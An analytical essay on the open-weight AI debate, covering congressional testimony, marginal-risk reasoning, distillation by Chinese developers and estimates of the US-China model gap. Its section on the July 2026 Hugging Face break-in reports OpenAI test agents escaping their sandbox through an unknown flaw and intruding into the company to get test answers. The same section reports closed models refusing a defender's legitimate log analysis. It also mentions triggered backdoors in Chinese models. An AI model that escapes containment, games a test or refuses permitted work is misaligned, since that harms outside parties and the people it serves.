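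Delangue's argument about smaller companies and specialized models was stronger. He told Lieu that a bank's chatbot did not need to discuss the meaning of life, so a cheaper model trained for the job would do. Research gives this some support. Miller and colleagues describe a team at Ohio State University that fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, one of which beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Most of the open models in their review are small enough to run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. But GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now old, so the result does not show that a specialized open model would beat a current closed one.

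Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) strongly defends open models but concedes that investors have put far less into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. It points to Linux and Android as signs that open systems can become profitable. LeCun had also cited Linux three years earlier, and Android is an odd choice for an argument about competition because Google develops it. So far, open weights have made it easier to build things with AI, but there is much less evidence that they help new companies catch up with the largest ones.

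### Defenders and the attack on Hugging Face

The argument that people can run an open model on their own machines has since become prominent, but Delangue and LeCun gave it little attention. Both discussed security mainly as something researchers would improve. Farshchi came closest to making the argument when he praised MosaicML, another of his firm's companies, for giving customers the entire model so they could keep their data private.

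Local models also avoid the wait for a distant data center, which a search-and-rescue drone may not have time for, and they keep working when the connection fails. But defenders of open models now usually cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could attack computer systems, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. They then tried to get the test answers from Hugging Face, which they had identified as a possible source.

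The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal systems (Hugging Face, 2026, *Security incident disclosure*). The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

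Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work, because analyzing an attack requires giving the model real attack commands, and the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their company's own computers. Hugging Face says that using AI in this way let it do in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left its systems.

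The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 both to detect the breach and to respond to it. But according to Hugging Face's own disclosure, an AI-assisted alarm system detected the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't name the model behind that system, and it mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis.

The episode is good evidence for the fairly narrow claim that safety filters on closed models can hinder a defender at a bad moment, and that a capable model on the defender's own machines can solve the problem. Hugging Face advised having such a model tested and ready before an attack. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

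The incident is weaker evidence for open release in general. A model that helps a defender read attack code will probably also help an attacker write it. The incident cannot show how much risk open release would add, because the attackers were OpenAI's own closed models, but it does show that keeping weights private does not guarantee safety. Liu reports that a legal group sued OpenAI over the break-in in September, seeking to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

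Closed companies could also remove some of the obstacle by giving known defenders a less restricted version. OpenAI has since put Hugging Face in such a program. But vetting takes time and would have to happen before the emergency, and a defender would still be sending sensitive logs to another company. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it already had the staff and computers to run a large model. A small hospital under attack might have neither, in which case free weights would not help much.

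### Two claims that have aged badly

LeCun's confidence that openness would keep America ahead now looks less justified. He expected the United States to improve its open models faster than rivals could build on them, but when Hugging Face, an American company, needed an open model in an emergency, it chose a Chinese one. That single choice does not show who is ahead, and competition with China involves far more than open models.

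LeCun also told senators that language models had "limited abilities to reason" and were far from human intelligence. Wan and colleagues note that by 2025 AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, OpenAI's models were finding unknown software flaws and combining them to break into a company. LeCun had recommended openly sharing "current technologies", which in September 2023 meant models like Llama 2. Anyone who cites his statement to support releasing a much more capable model needs to make a new safety case for that model.

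## The case for limits on release in prepared statements

On July 25, 2023, two months before LeCun recommended openness to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what they feared from powerful AI. Their prepared statements are mostly about AI in general and mention open models in only a few sentences. But several of the rules they proposed depend on a developer still controlling its model after release, so those rules would have been hardest on developers who publish weights.

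### What the three witnesses asked for

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was most worried about biology. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study, carried out by Anthropic with biosecurity experts, of whether language models could supply the specialized knowledge that a would-be attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply the rest within two to three years. He gave no details but offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check the study.

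He raised open models near the end of his argument, writing that even if responsible companies dealt with the danger, other people could train a model from scratch, steal one, or repurpose an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. He also listed "uncontrolled release" and theft as ways trained models could leave American hands. He wanted new models to pass safety tests during development and again before release, with national security risks tested first and NIST in charge. He conceded that such rules might slow AI development substantially.

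In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) named four things that determine how much harm an AI system can do: who has access to it, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control over who can use the model and what they connect it to. Bengio compared powerful AI to passenger jets, which very few people are allowed to fly. He asked for licenses for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, and for a register of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Above "a critical threshold of competency", which he did not define, only license holders would get the code and the trained model.

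He was blunter at the hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, he told Senator Blumenthal that one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought governments could achieve this because very few companies could train such models.

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, argued for acting quickly, partly because the spread of open-source language models would make any law harder to enforce. He proposed a new agency, licenses for providers, and registration of AI systems and the hardware they run on. A system that copied itself or broke into other computers would have to leave the market at once. He argued that licensing need not be onerous, since American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit and about 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

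Russell doubted that any of this would stop people who meant to break the law, because he thought policing the spread of software was "essentially impossible". He saw more promise in controlling hardware, since only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips. Governments could require computers to refuse any program without an authorized signature or, eventually, any program without a mathematical proof of its safety. He preferred the proof because it would not need a licensing authority to decide what people could run. He called the change "a huge lift". It was the only proposal from the three witnesses that might have stopped copies people had already downloaded, and even then only on new machines.

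### What a developer cannot do after release

Russell proposed requiring every provider to have a working way to shut down its system, including "any copies or derived active artefacts", and to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate itself. A company with a closed model could comply by turning off its servers, but a company that had published its weights could not, because nobody can recall them. Read literally, the rule would have the same effect as a ban on open release for every model it covered, although Russell did not call for such a ban.

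Forced recalls would also work badly for open-weight models. Russell told the subcommittee that the threat of a recall would give a company a strong reason to understand its systems beforehand, because it might go out of business if it could not show that a recalled system was fixed. A company that gives its model away has less revenue to lose, and the downloaded copies would keep working after a recall.

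Amodei also wrote that it was hard to learn everything a model might do wrong without first deploying it widely. A closed developer can withdraw a version that turns out badly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but an open developer cannot. This argument depends on tests sometimes missing serious problems, not on a forecast of when AI will become dangerous. Llama 2 cannot be recalled either, but that matters less now that far more capable models are available.

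Amodei described two safeguards at Anthropic. The company trained its model to refuse harmful requests and built other systems to detect and stop users who broke its rules. Neither would stop a determined person with a private copy of a model, and Bengio told senators that adapting a published model cost very little compared with the roughly $100 million it cost to train one.

Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House Homeland Security subcommittee in June 2026 that distillation passes on a stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the new model, "malicious actors of all kinds" can use those abilities without safeguards. His example was DeepSeek, which has been accused of distilling American models. He cited a CSIS analysis reporting that attackers have used it. He did not estimate how much ability distillation transfers.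 If distilled models are much weaker than the originals, publishing them adds less danger than he implied.

Bengio also wanted requests to be screened automatically for signs of terrorism or other dangerous aims, which requires a company between the user and the model. Meserole's evidence of misuse came largely from companies in that position. Citing threat reports by Google and Anthropic, he told members that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI at many stages of their attacks, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI. When someone runs an open model privately, its developer has no record of the use. Investigators may find traces of an open model after an attack, but a shortage of reports about open models is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using them.

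All three witnesses expected the danger to grow with capability. To support this, Amodei told senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. He said that multiplying the three gives a rough measure of a system's power. His figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. The ability to cause harm may not rise at the same rate, but if it grew anywhere near that fast, a judgment about which models were safe to publish would soon be out of date.

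In his statement, Bengio counted LeCun among the scientists who now thought human-level AI might be between a few years and a couple of decades away, but LeCun did not draw the same conclusion about openness.

### Marginal risk, with a worked example

None of this shows the marginal risk of a particular release, which depends on what people could have done without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a given year want to carry out some dangerous task. Without help from AI, 1 percent of them would succeed, and with help from a certain model, 3 percent would. A company is deciding whether to publish that model's weights. If it does, everyone who wants the model's help will get it.

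In one version of the example, equally capable closed models are easy to use and have weak safeguards, so 900 of the 1,000 people could get the same help from them anyway. In the other, the closed models are just as capable but have effective safeguards, so only 50 people could.

| Invented figures | Closed rivals easy to misuse | Closed rivals hard to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| People who get AI help without the release | 900 | 50 |
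| Successes without the release | 28 | 11 |
| Successes after the release | 30 | 30 |
| **Successes added by the release** | **2** | **19** |

Both columns have the same model and the same final number of successes, but they differ in how many of those successes would have happened without the release. Someone who compared the release with a world without AI would count 20 extra successes in both columns, which would greatly exaggerate the effect of publishing the model in the left-hand column.

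The test has two weaknesses that favor publication. If regulators compare each new model only with the ones already available, they may approve a long series of increases that each look small. Ten releases that each added two successes would raise the total from 10 to 30. The comparison can also go out of date. If the company publishes in the left-hand situation and the closed developers later improve their safeguards until only 50 people can misuse their models, successes would stay at 30, whereas they would have fallen to 11 if the company had kept its weights private.

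A full accounting would also include benefits, such as those to the defenders at Hugging Face who needed a model they could run themselves. These are harder to put in a table because the people who gain from an open model are usually not the people it puts at risk.

Russell's evidence shows why the comparison is needed. He cited an experiment in which chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to MIT students within an hour and gave practical advice. That is alarming, but his statement did not report what the students could have found in the same hour with a search engine. He also described a drug-discovery system that researchers had used to propose poisons. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons, but predicting that a molecule is toxic is still far short of making a weapon. Amodei's study came closer to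 the needed comparison because it examined knowledge that was missing from Google and textbooks.

OpenAI tried to measure the risk directly before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, on the assumption that somebody else would try. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "high" risk level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. These results supported publication, but they came from the company that wanted to publish, and they covered only the attacks its researchers thought to try.

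### Trials, forecasts and safeguards since 2025

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. Some signs in its favor had appeared by September 2024, when William Saunders, the former OpenAI employee, told the same subcommittee that the company's newest system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, according to Hendrix's transcript. Amodei, however, was most worried that AI would let many more people, not just experts, attempt an attack.

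*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks that together resemble the work needed to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt the tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main test. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

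This trial is better evidence than a chatbot's answers because people had to do the physical work themselves. It is not very reassuring, though, because the percentages represent four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models are now more than a year old. It suggests that, as of mid-2025, the risk Amodei forecast was developing more slowly than he predicted.

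AI has advanced faster in hacking. Meserole told the House subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws on its own. He argued that this should not have surprised anyone, because researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a hard software engineering test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent in a year. The leading models reached about 80 percent, and Mythos reached 93 percent. He expected small operators in water, energy, health care and local government to suffer most, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers used to ignore.

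Mythos is a closed model, and Anthropic published those results in April 2026. If open models trail the frontier by six months to a year, as Epoch AI estimates, people should be able to download a model with similar abilities between about October 2026 and April 2027. Whether that adds much risk depends on how well the closed models' safeguards are working by then.

There has been some progress on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Most developers train a model on data that includes dangerous material and then teach it to refuse certain requests, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, so that the models never learned it. They then tried to teach the models the missing material.

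The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, so developers might be able to make a model safer without making it less useful.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for. It would also be hard to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as repairing it. The models were also small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering still weakens the claim that nothing can be done once weights are public, since a developer can do a good deal before publishing them. But it only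 makes an attack harder, as Casper and colleagues concluded about safeguards in general.

### What limits would cost

Defenders of open release can fairly say that the witnesses in 2023 based their calls for heavy rules on a confidential study, a student experiment and a forecast. The later trial suggests that the forecast was too early, at least for beginners in biology. The best reply is that some harms are too large to wait for. Bengio urged senators not to wait for a rare disaster, and a law passed afterward would come too late for weights that were already public. This is a good argument for testing models early, but a weaker one for restricting models that have passed.

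Limits would also hinder research. Miller and colleagues found many kinds of study that require weights. Under Bengio's plan, a graduate student who wanted to examine a model above the threshold would have to work for a license holder. Bengio wanted safety research to be open-access, but other scientists cannot repeat a published experiment without access to the model. The effect would depend on the threshold Congress set. Most of the open models in Miller and colleagues' review were small, so a high threshold would not affect most of that work. It would still affect safety researchers who need to study the most capable systems, which Bengio considered the most dangerous.

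Limits on release could also benefit companies that sell closed models. Amodei's company was one of these, and he confirmed to Senator Hawley that Google owned roughly a tenth of the company. A large company can absorb the cost of tests and licenses more easily than a university or a start-up, and every limit on free models removes some competition for paid ones. In 2024, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, listed a less concentrated market among the benefits of open weights. But commercial interest cannot explain the whole case for limits, because the two professors were not selling a chatbot and Bengio asked for stricter limits on access than Amodei did.

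Bengio himself saw the danger of concentrating control over AI. He proposed using public funding or a duty to serve the public to bind a substantial share of the licensed organizations to spread the benefits of AI. This might keep a few companies from controlling AI, but the government would still decide who could have the most capable models.

Meserole's position is less clear. His forum's members include both publishers of open weights and sellers of closed models. He declined to advocate particular policies, but wrote that any effort to protect American infrastructure would be "ineffective" without a parallel effort against unauthorized distillation. Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit directly from such an effort, whether or not it made infrastructure safer.

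### Testing, licensing, liability and bans

Supporters and opponents of limits often discuss these proposals as if they were one policy. They would affect open models in very different ways.

Amodei's main request was for testing before release. A developer could still publish the weights of any model that passed. Deciding what to test is difficult. If examiners try only the version the developer intends to publish, a dangerous model could pass because it refuses harmful requests, and someone could remove those refusals after release. If they test the model after trying to strip its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, they can judge the risks of open release much better, but a capable model is also more likely to fail. Amodei did not choose between these approaches in his statement.

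Licensing goes further, at least in Bengio's version. A developer could share the weights of a model above his threshold only with other license holders, which would end open release in the usual sense for those models but change nothing for models below the threshold. Russell asked for a different kind of license, one for providers that did not by itself limit who could hold a model.

Liability would let developers decide whether to publish a model but make them pay for some of the harm that followed. Bengio asked for liability incentives, and Blumenthal noted "nodding heads" among the witnesses when he proposed letting people sue AI companies. None of the three witnesses explained who should pay when a stranger downloads a model, retrains it and hurts someone. Courts could hold the developer responsible because the misuse was foreseeable, or they could blame only the stranger, who may be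 impossible to find or have no money. A strict enough liability rule could stop companies from publishing weights even if no law banned it, since no insurer would want to cover every possible use of a model forever.

In his statement, Bengio supported criminal penalties for developing or deploying AI with dangerous capabilities, which would apply to closed models as well as open ones. He came closest to calling for a ban on open weights in his remark to Blumenthal about releasing no more large pretrained models. Neither Russell nor Amodei asked for such a ban in writing.

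In July 2026 Anthropic said that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models. Amodei's 2023 statement is consistent with that, because he asked for tests that any developer could try to pass. A demanding test could still keep some models' weights private, which might seem little different from a ban to a developer whose model failed. But unlike a ban, Amodei's proposal would let a developer publish a powerful model if its safeguards were good enough to pass.

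## Chinese models and the competitiveness argument

In July 2023 Bengio thought governments could stop the publication of powerful models because very few companies could train them. By January 2025 a Chinese company could train such models and was publishing them for free.

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024 and of R1 on January 20, 2025, and launched a free chatbot app that overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. A week after R1 came out, US stocks lost about $1 trillion, $589 billion of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Thierer (2025), *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, some market watchers blamed R1. Congress could have stopped Meta or OpenAI from publishing weights, but programmers abroad who wanted a free model would then have used the Chinese one. In the hearings that followed, members and witnesses mostly asked whose published weights the world would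 use.

### Two readings of DeepSeek

The House Science subcommittee on research and technology held its hearing on DeepSeek on April 8, 2025. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute titled the first part of his statement "China Has Caught Up". Ten months earlier, he had told the Joint Economic Committee that America was lucky it did not yet have to worry about a surprise from China. In the 2025 statement, he wrote that DeepSeek's R1 competed well with the leading American models at a lower cost, and that Alibaba, Tencent and a start-up called Manus had all announced strong systems within two months of R1. He did not try to measure the gap between the two countries.

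Commentators had compared DeepSeek's R1 model to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Washington in 1957. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, called the comparison "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading" (Fist, 2025). He judged that DeepSeek's best work matched American models from mid-2024, which put it about eight months behind the leaders. It also ran on Nvidia's chips and used the transformer, a design from Google researchers.

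Thierer and Fist disagreed about export controls on chips. Thierer thought America would not "bottle up" Chinese AI with trade restrictions. Fist called the controls the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle to China reaching parity. He quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

Both wanted more American open models. Thierer listed this first among eight recommendations, but he did not explain what Congress should do about it, and he dismissed "industrial policy gimmicks". Several of his other recommendations would loosen or block regulation, including a national framework to override or pause nearly 1,000 state and local AI proposals. Fist proposed government prizes open only to American developers and paid only if the winner published the model. He also wanted the National AI Research Resource to host American open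 models so that start-ups and researchers could use them cheaply. He worried that large organizations take so long to approve new software that many would stay with whichever open model they chose first.

Their fears about Chinese models differed too. Thierer was concerned with values. DeepSeek had built censorship into R1, and he thought China would export its system of control along with its software. Users can try to remove the censorship by fine-tuning the model, though many will not bother. Fist was more concerned with hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when triggered by, for example, a date or signs that it is running inside an American organization. He thought the risk was probably not acute while people used Chinese models only as chatbots, but expected it to grow as companies let AI agents maintain their software. In their statements, neither dwelt on the main danger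 cited in the 2023 case for limits, that someone might use a published model to build a weapon.

### Checking Fist's figures

Fist wrote that people had used DeepSeek's app over 800 million times in March 2025, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT, about six times as many. His footnote cites a popularity ranking on a website about AI tools, but the page is for February, so either the month or the reference is wrong. He also did not define a "use". If it meant a visit, one person who opened the chatbot once a day in March would count 31 times.

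Chatbot use is also a poor measure of an open model's reach, because it leaves out any company that ran R1 on its own servers or rented it from an American cloud provider. The figure mainly measures how many people were willing to send their questions to a Chinese company's app.

Fist's figures for Hugging Face are more relevant. He described DeepSeek as "not far behind" Meta there, though its models had about half as many downloads, at over 12 million to Meta's 24 million. DeepSeek was still much closer to Meta in downloads than to OpenAI in chatbot use. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because a cloud provider may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated test may download the same model every night.

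The eight-month lag rests on a single comparison. According to Fist's footnote, V3 performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months before V3. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the gap between releases was about six months. More importantly, the comparison leaves out R1, the model that caused the alarm. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had previewed its first such model, o1, only four months earlier. Fist's figure is reasonable for V3 but probably too long for R1.

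He was also a little too relaxed about V3's low cost. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing to train V3, about a tenth of what Fist estimated for equivalent American models eight months earlier. He said V3 "wasn't too far off" the industry trend, in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. But at that rate, costs fall only about 2.5-fold in eight months. If both cost figures are right, V3 cost about a quarter of what the trend would predict.

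### How much Chinese progress rests on distillation

A year later, witnesses were arguing about how Chinese developers had nearly caught up with American ones. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, described more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts by three companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

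All the witnesses who discussed these reports accepted that distillation was happening. They disagreed about how much it mattered.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute made the strongest claim, telling the House China committee on April 16 that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" distillation (Mahmood, 2026, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). He noted that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from ordinary web pages, since many contain ChatGPT's answers.

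Mahmood's main argument was that Chinese models had stayed about seven months behind American ones. He thought independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce so steady a gap, whereas copying naturally would. But a steady gap can arise without copying. Fist reported that the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, which means it halves every six months. At that rate, if a Chinese developer had half its American rival's budget and both budgets stayed constant, it would reach each new level six months later through its own work alone. Mahmood conceded later in the statement that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

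At the House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on June 4, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum used the opposite pattern to support a similar conclusion. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said that the gap between American and foreign models had "collapsed" from 12 to 18 months to about four to six, while an elaborate system for distilling American models had developed. He thought the two were related. If both a steady gap and a shrinking one are treated as signs of distillation, the size of the gap is weak evidence of whether it is occurring.

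Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who testified beside Mahmood, wanted to prevent distillation but did not think it fully explained China's progress. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), he pointed to original engineering. Chinese developers make heavy use of designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, which saves computing power. DeepSeek also found a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts, which its competitor Z.ai adopted. These examples show that Chinese engineers are inventive, especially at saving money. They are weaker evidence about where the models' knowledge came from, because a company can invent a more efficient design and then train it on a rival's answers.

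Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified on April 22 that developers now use distillation mostly to produce training data (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said it can help them speed up or skip parts of the work, but they cannot use it to copy a whole model, and they still need chips, people and training methods. She considered it unlikely that distillation was "the sole—or even primary—factor" in China's ability to keep close. She also said that public information did not show how large its role was.

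| Witness or official | Role of distillation in Chinese progress | Main evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmood | The foundation of most of it | Companies' reports; a steady seven-month gap |
| Meserole | A cause of the shrinking gap | The gap shrank as distillation networks grew |
| Chan | A limited boost | Original research and more efficient designs |
| Toner | Some benefit, probably not the main factor | Distillation supplies only part of what training needs |
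| Bessent | Theft, size not estimated | Heavy querying of American models |

In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had made "hundreds of millions of hits" on American models and compared the results to counterfeit goods, according to MeriTalk. That is far more than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported, though Bessent was talking about the whole industry and may have been counting something else. On September 15 he told the House Financial Services Committee that distillation was a polite scientific word for stealing, according to *美财长放话：这是反制中国的一种方式* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 观察者网 relayed a South China Morning Post article. The week before, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency had accused leading Chinese companies of malicious distillation. China's embassy called the charge baseless and said developers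 everywhere, including American ones, used the technique.

The embassy is right that distillation is common. Google distills its large Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions, as Toner told the senators. The American companies complain that the Chinese developers broke their terms of service by using the outputs to build competing products. Toner described this as a breach of contract, and thought that recreating a competitor's training data might also count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sided more with Mahmood, finding that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

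Better evidence could come from inside the Chinese companies. Toner asked for the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether those companies were coordinating their distillation and whether their emails or memos described it. Outsiders can also watch what happens when an American company restricts access to a model, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 by giving Mythos only to selected organizations. The restriction made Mythos much harder to distill, so if Chinese progress depended mainly on distillation, Chinese models should have taken unusually long to match it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored only 32.2 percent that July on a British and American government assessment of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent. But that was only a few months after Mythos appeared,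 so an ordinary lag would explain the result equally well.

### How far behind, and how widely used

Several groups have measured the gap since Fist testified, and their results are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, then calculates how long Chinese models take to match earlier American ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), a later Epoch AI comparison, uses the same index but compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country.

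The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, also used unpublished tests. CAISI's estimate appears in the title of an online discussion of its May 2026 evaluation, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index compared the scores of the top American and Chinese models.

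| Measurement | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Top American and Chinese models in March 2026 | American lead of 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models, partly on unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |

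Mahmood cited the average gap from Epoch AI's first result, but the gap has varied between four and 14 months. That is not especially steady, which is a further problem for Mahmood's argument.

Stanford concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", but a small difference in scores can represent several months of work. On Epoch AI's scale, the eight points between open and closed models are only about 5 percent of GPT-5's score of 150. The two groups do contradict each other on who has led. Stanford found that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

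Estimates of the lag can differ even when they use the same index. Epoch AI has found that the best models gain about 14 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point gap should take about seven months to close, yet Edwards and Emberson reported a lag of four. This may be partly because scores rise in jumps as companies release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that two models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst must either match the trailing model to an earlier one slightly above or below it or fit smooth lines through both sets of scores. The estimated lag therefore depends partly on the method.

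CAISI's unpublished tests have the advantage that developers cannot train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests, and a participant in the online discussion noted that this let the American government report American wins on tests only it could run. Together, the measurements suggest that Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. This does not support Thierer's claim that China had caught up, but it does suggest that Chinese models could compete with American models from the previous year.

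Adoption is harder to measure. In April 2026 Chan told the House committee that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers were basing more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity. A year earlier, Meta had twice as many downloads as DeepSeek, according to Fist's figures. Chan's chart comes from the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models and so has an interest in showing that they need help.

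Counting derivative models partly avoids the problem of automated downloads, since someone had to alter each model and upload the result. But the count includes trivial changes and omits versions that companies keep private. Neither measure shows how much the models are used or how much money they make. Chan noted that American companies earn far more from their mostly closed models. He also cited Airbnb, whose chief executive said its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Such examples show that serious companies use Chinese models, but not how many do. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November that use was widespread across the American economy and that much of it was hard to track.

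### One premise, several policies

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that Chinese open models are spreading, but they disagree about what Congress should do. Each proposal also depends on claims that do not follow from that spread.

#### Paying for American open models

At the June 4 hearing, subcommittee chairman Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, called in his opening statement for a "serious strategy" to produce capable American models, especially open-weight ones. Jack Cable, chief executive of the software security company Corridor, then asked the government to fund them. He said the United States had no open-weight models at the frontier, and that companies used Chinese ones because they performed best. Chan had suggested financial or other incentives for American developers. Bessent told the House in September that more American open-source AI was key to competing with China (Revell,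 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

This would work only if users switched to the American models. Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen as fast, capable and cheap, so an American replacement would need to match it on all three. The government would also have to keep paying, because any prize-winning model would soon be out of date. DeepSeek's V3 was months behind when it came out. Fist noted that federal research agencies under the Science Committee's jurisdiction offered over $60 million in prizes in 2024, which would cover the computing for several models like V3 at DeepSeek's reported cost. By comparison, Chan put Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years.

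Supporters also assume that a country gains power over the people who use its models. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton wanted foreign customers to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies", according to a letter from his office. Ogles feared that the world would come to depend on Chinese AI as it had on other Chinese technologies. With open weights, that dependence is fairly weak. A phone company with Chinese equipment needs spare parts and updates from the manufacturer, but a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides, and depends on China mainly for the next version.

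American open models would also be available to China. One of Fist's own footnotes cites a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama to develop an AI model for military use. This makes Bessent's position somewhat awkward, because he wanted to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models, and they would not need fraudulent accounts to learn from an open one.

Thierer's cheaper alternative was to remove regulatory obstacles. That would help only if regulation kept American companies from publishing their best models. Chan blamed commercial incentives, and repealing every AI rule would not remove those incentives for a company that earns billions from a closed model.

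#### Restricting Chinese models

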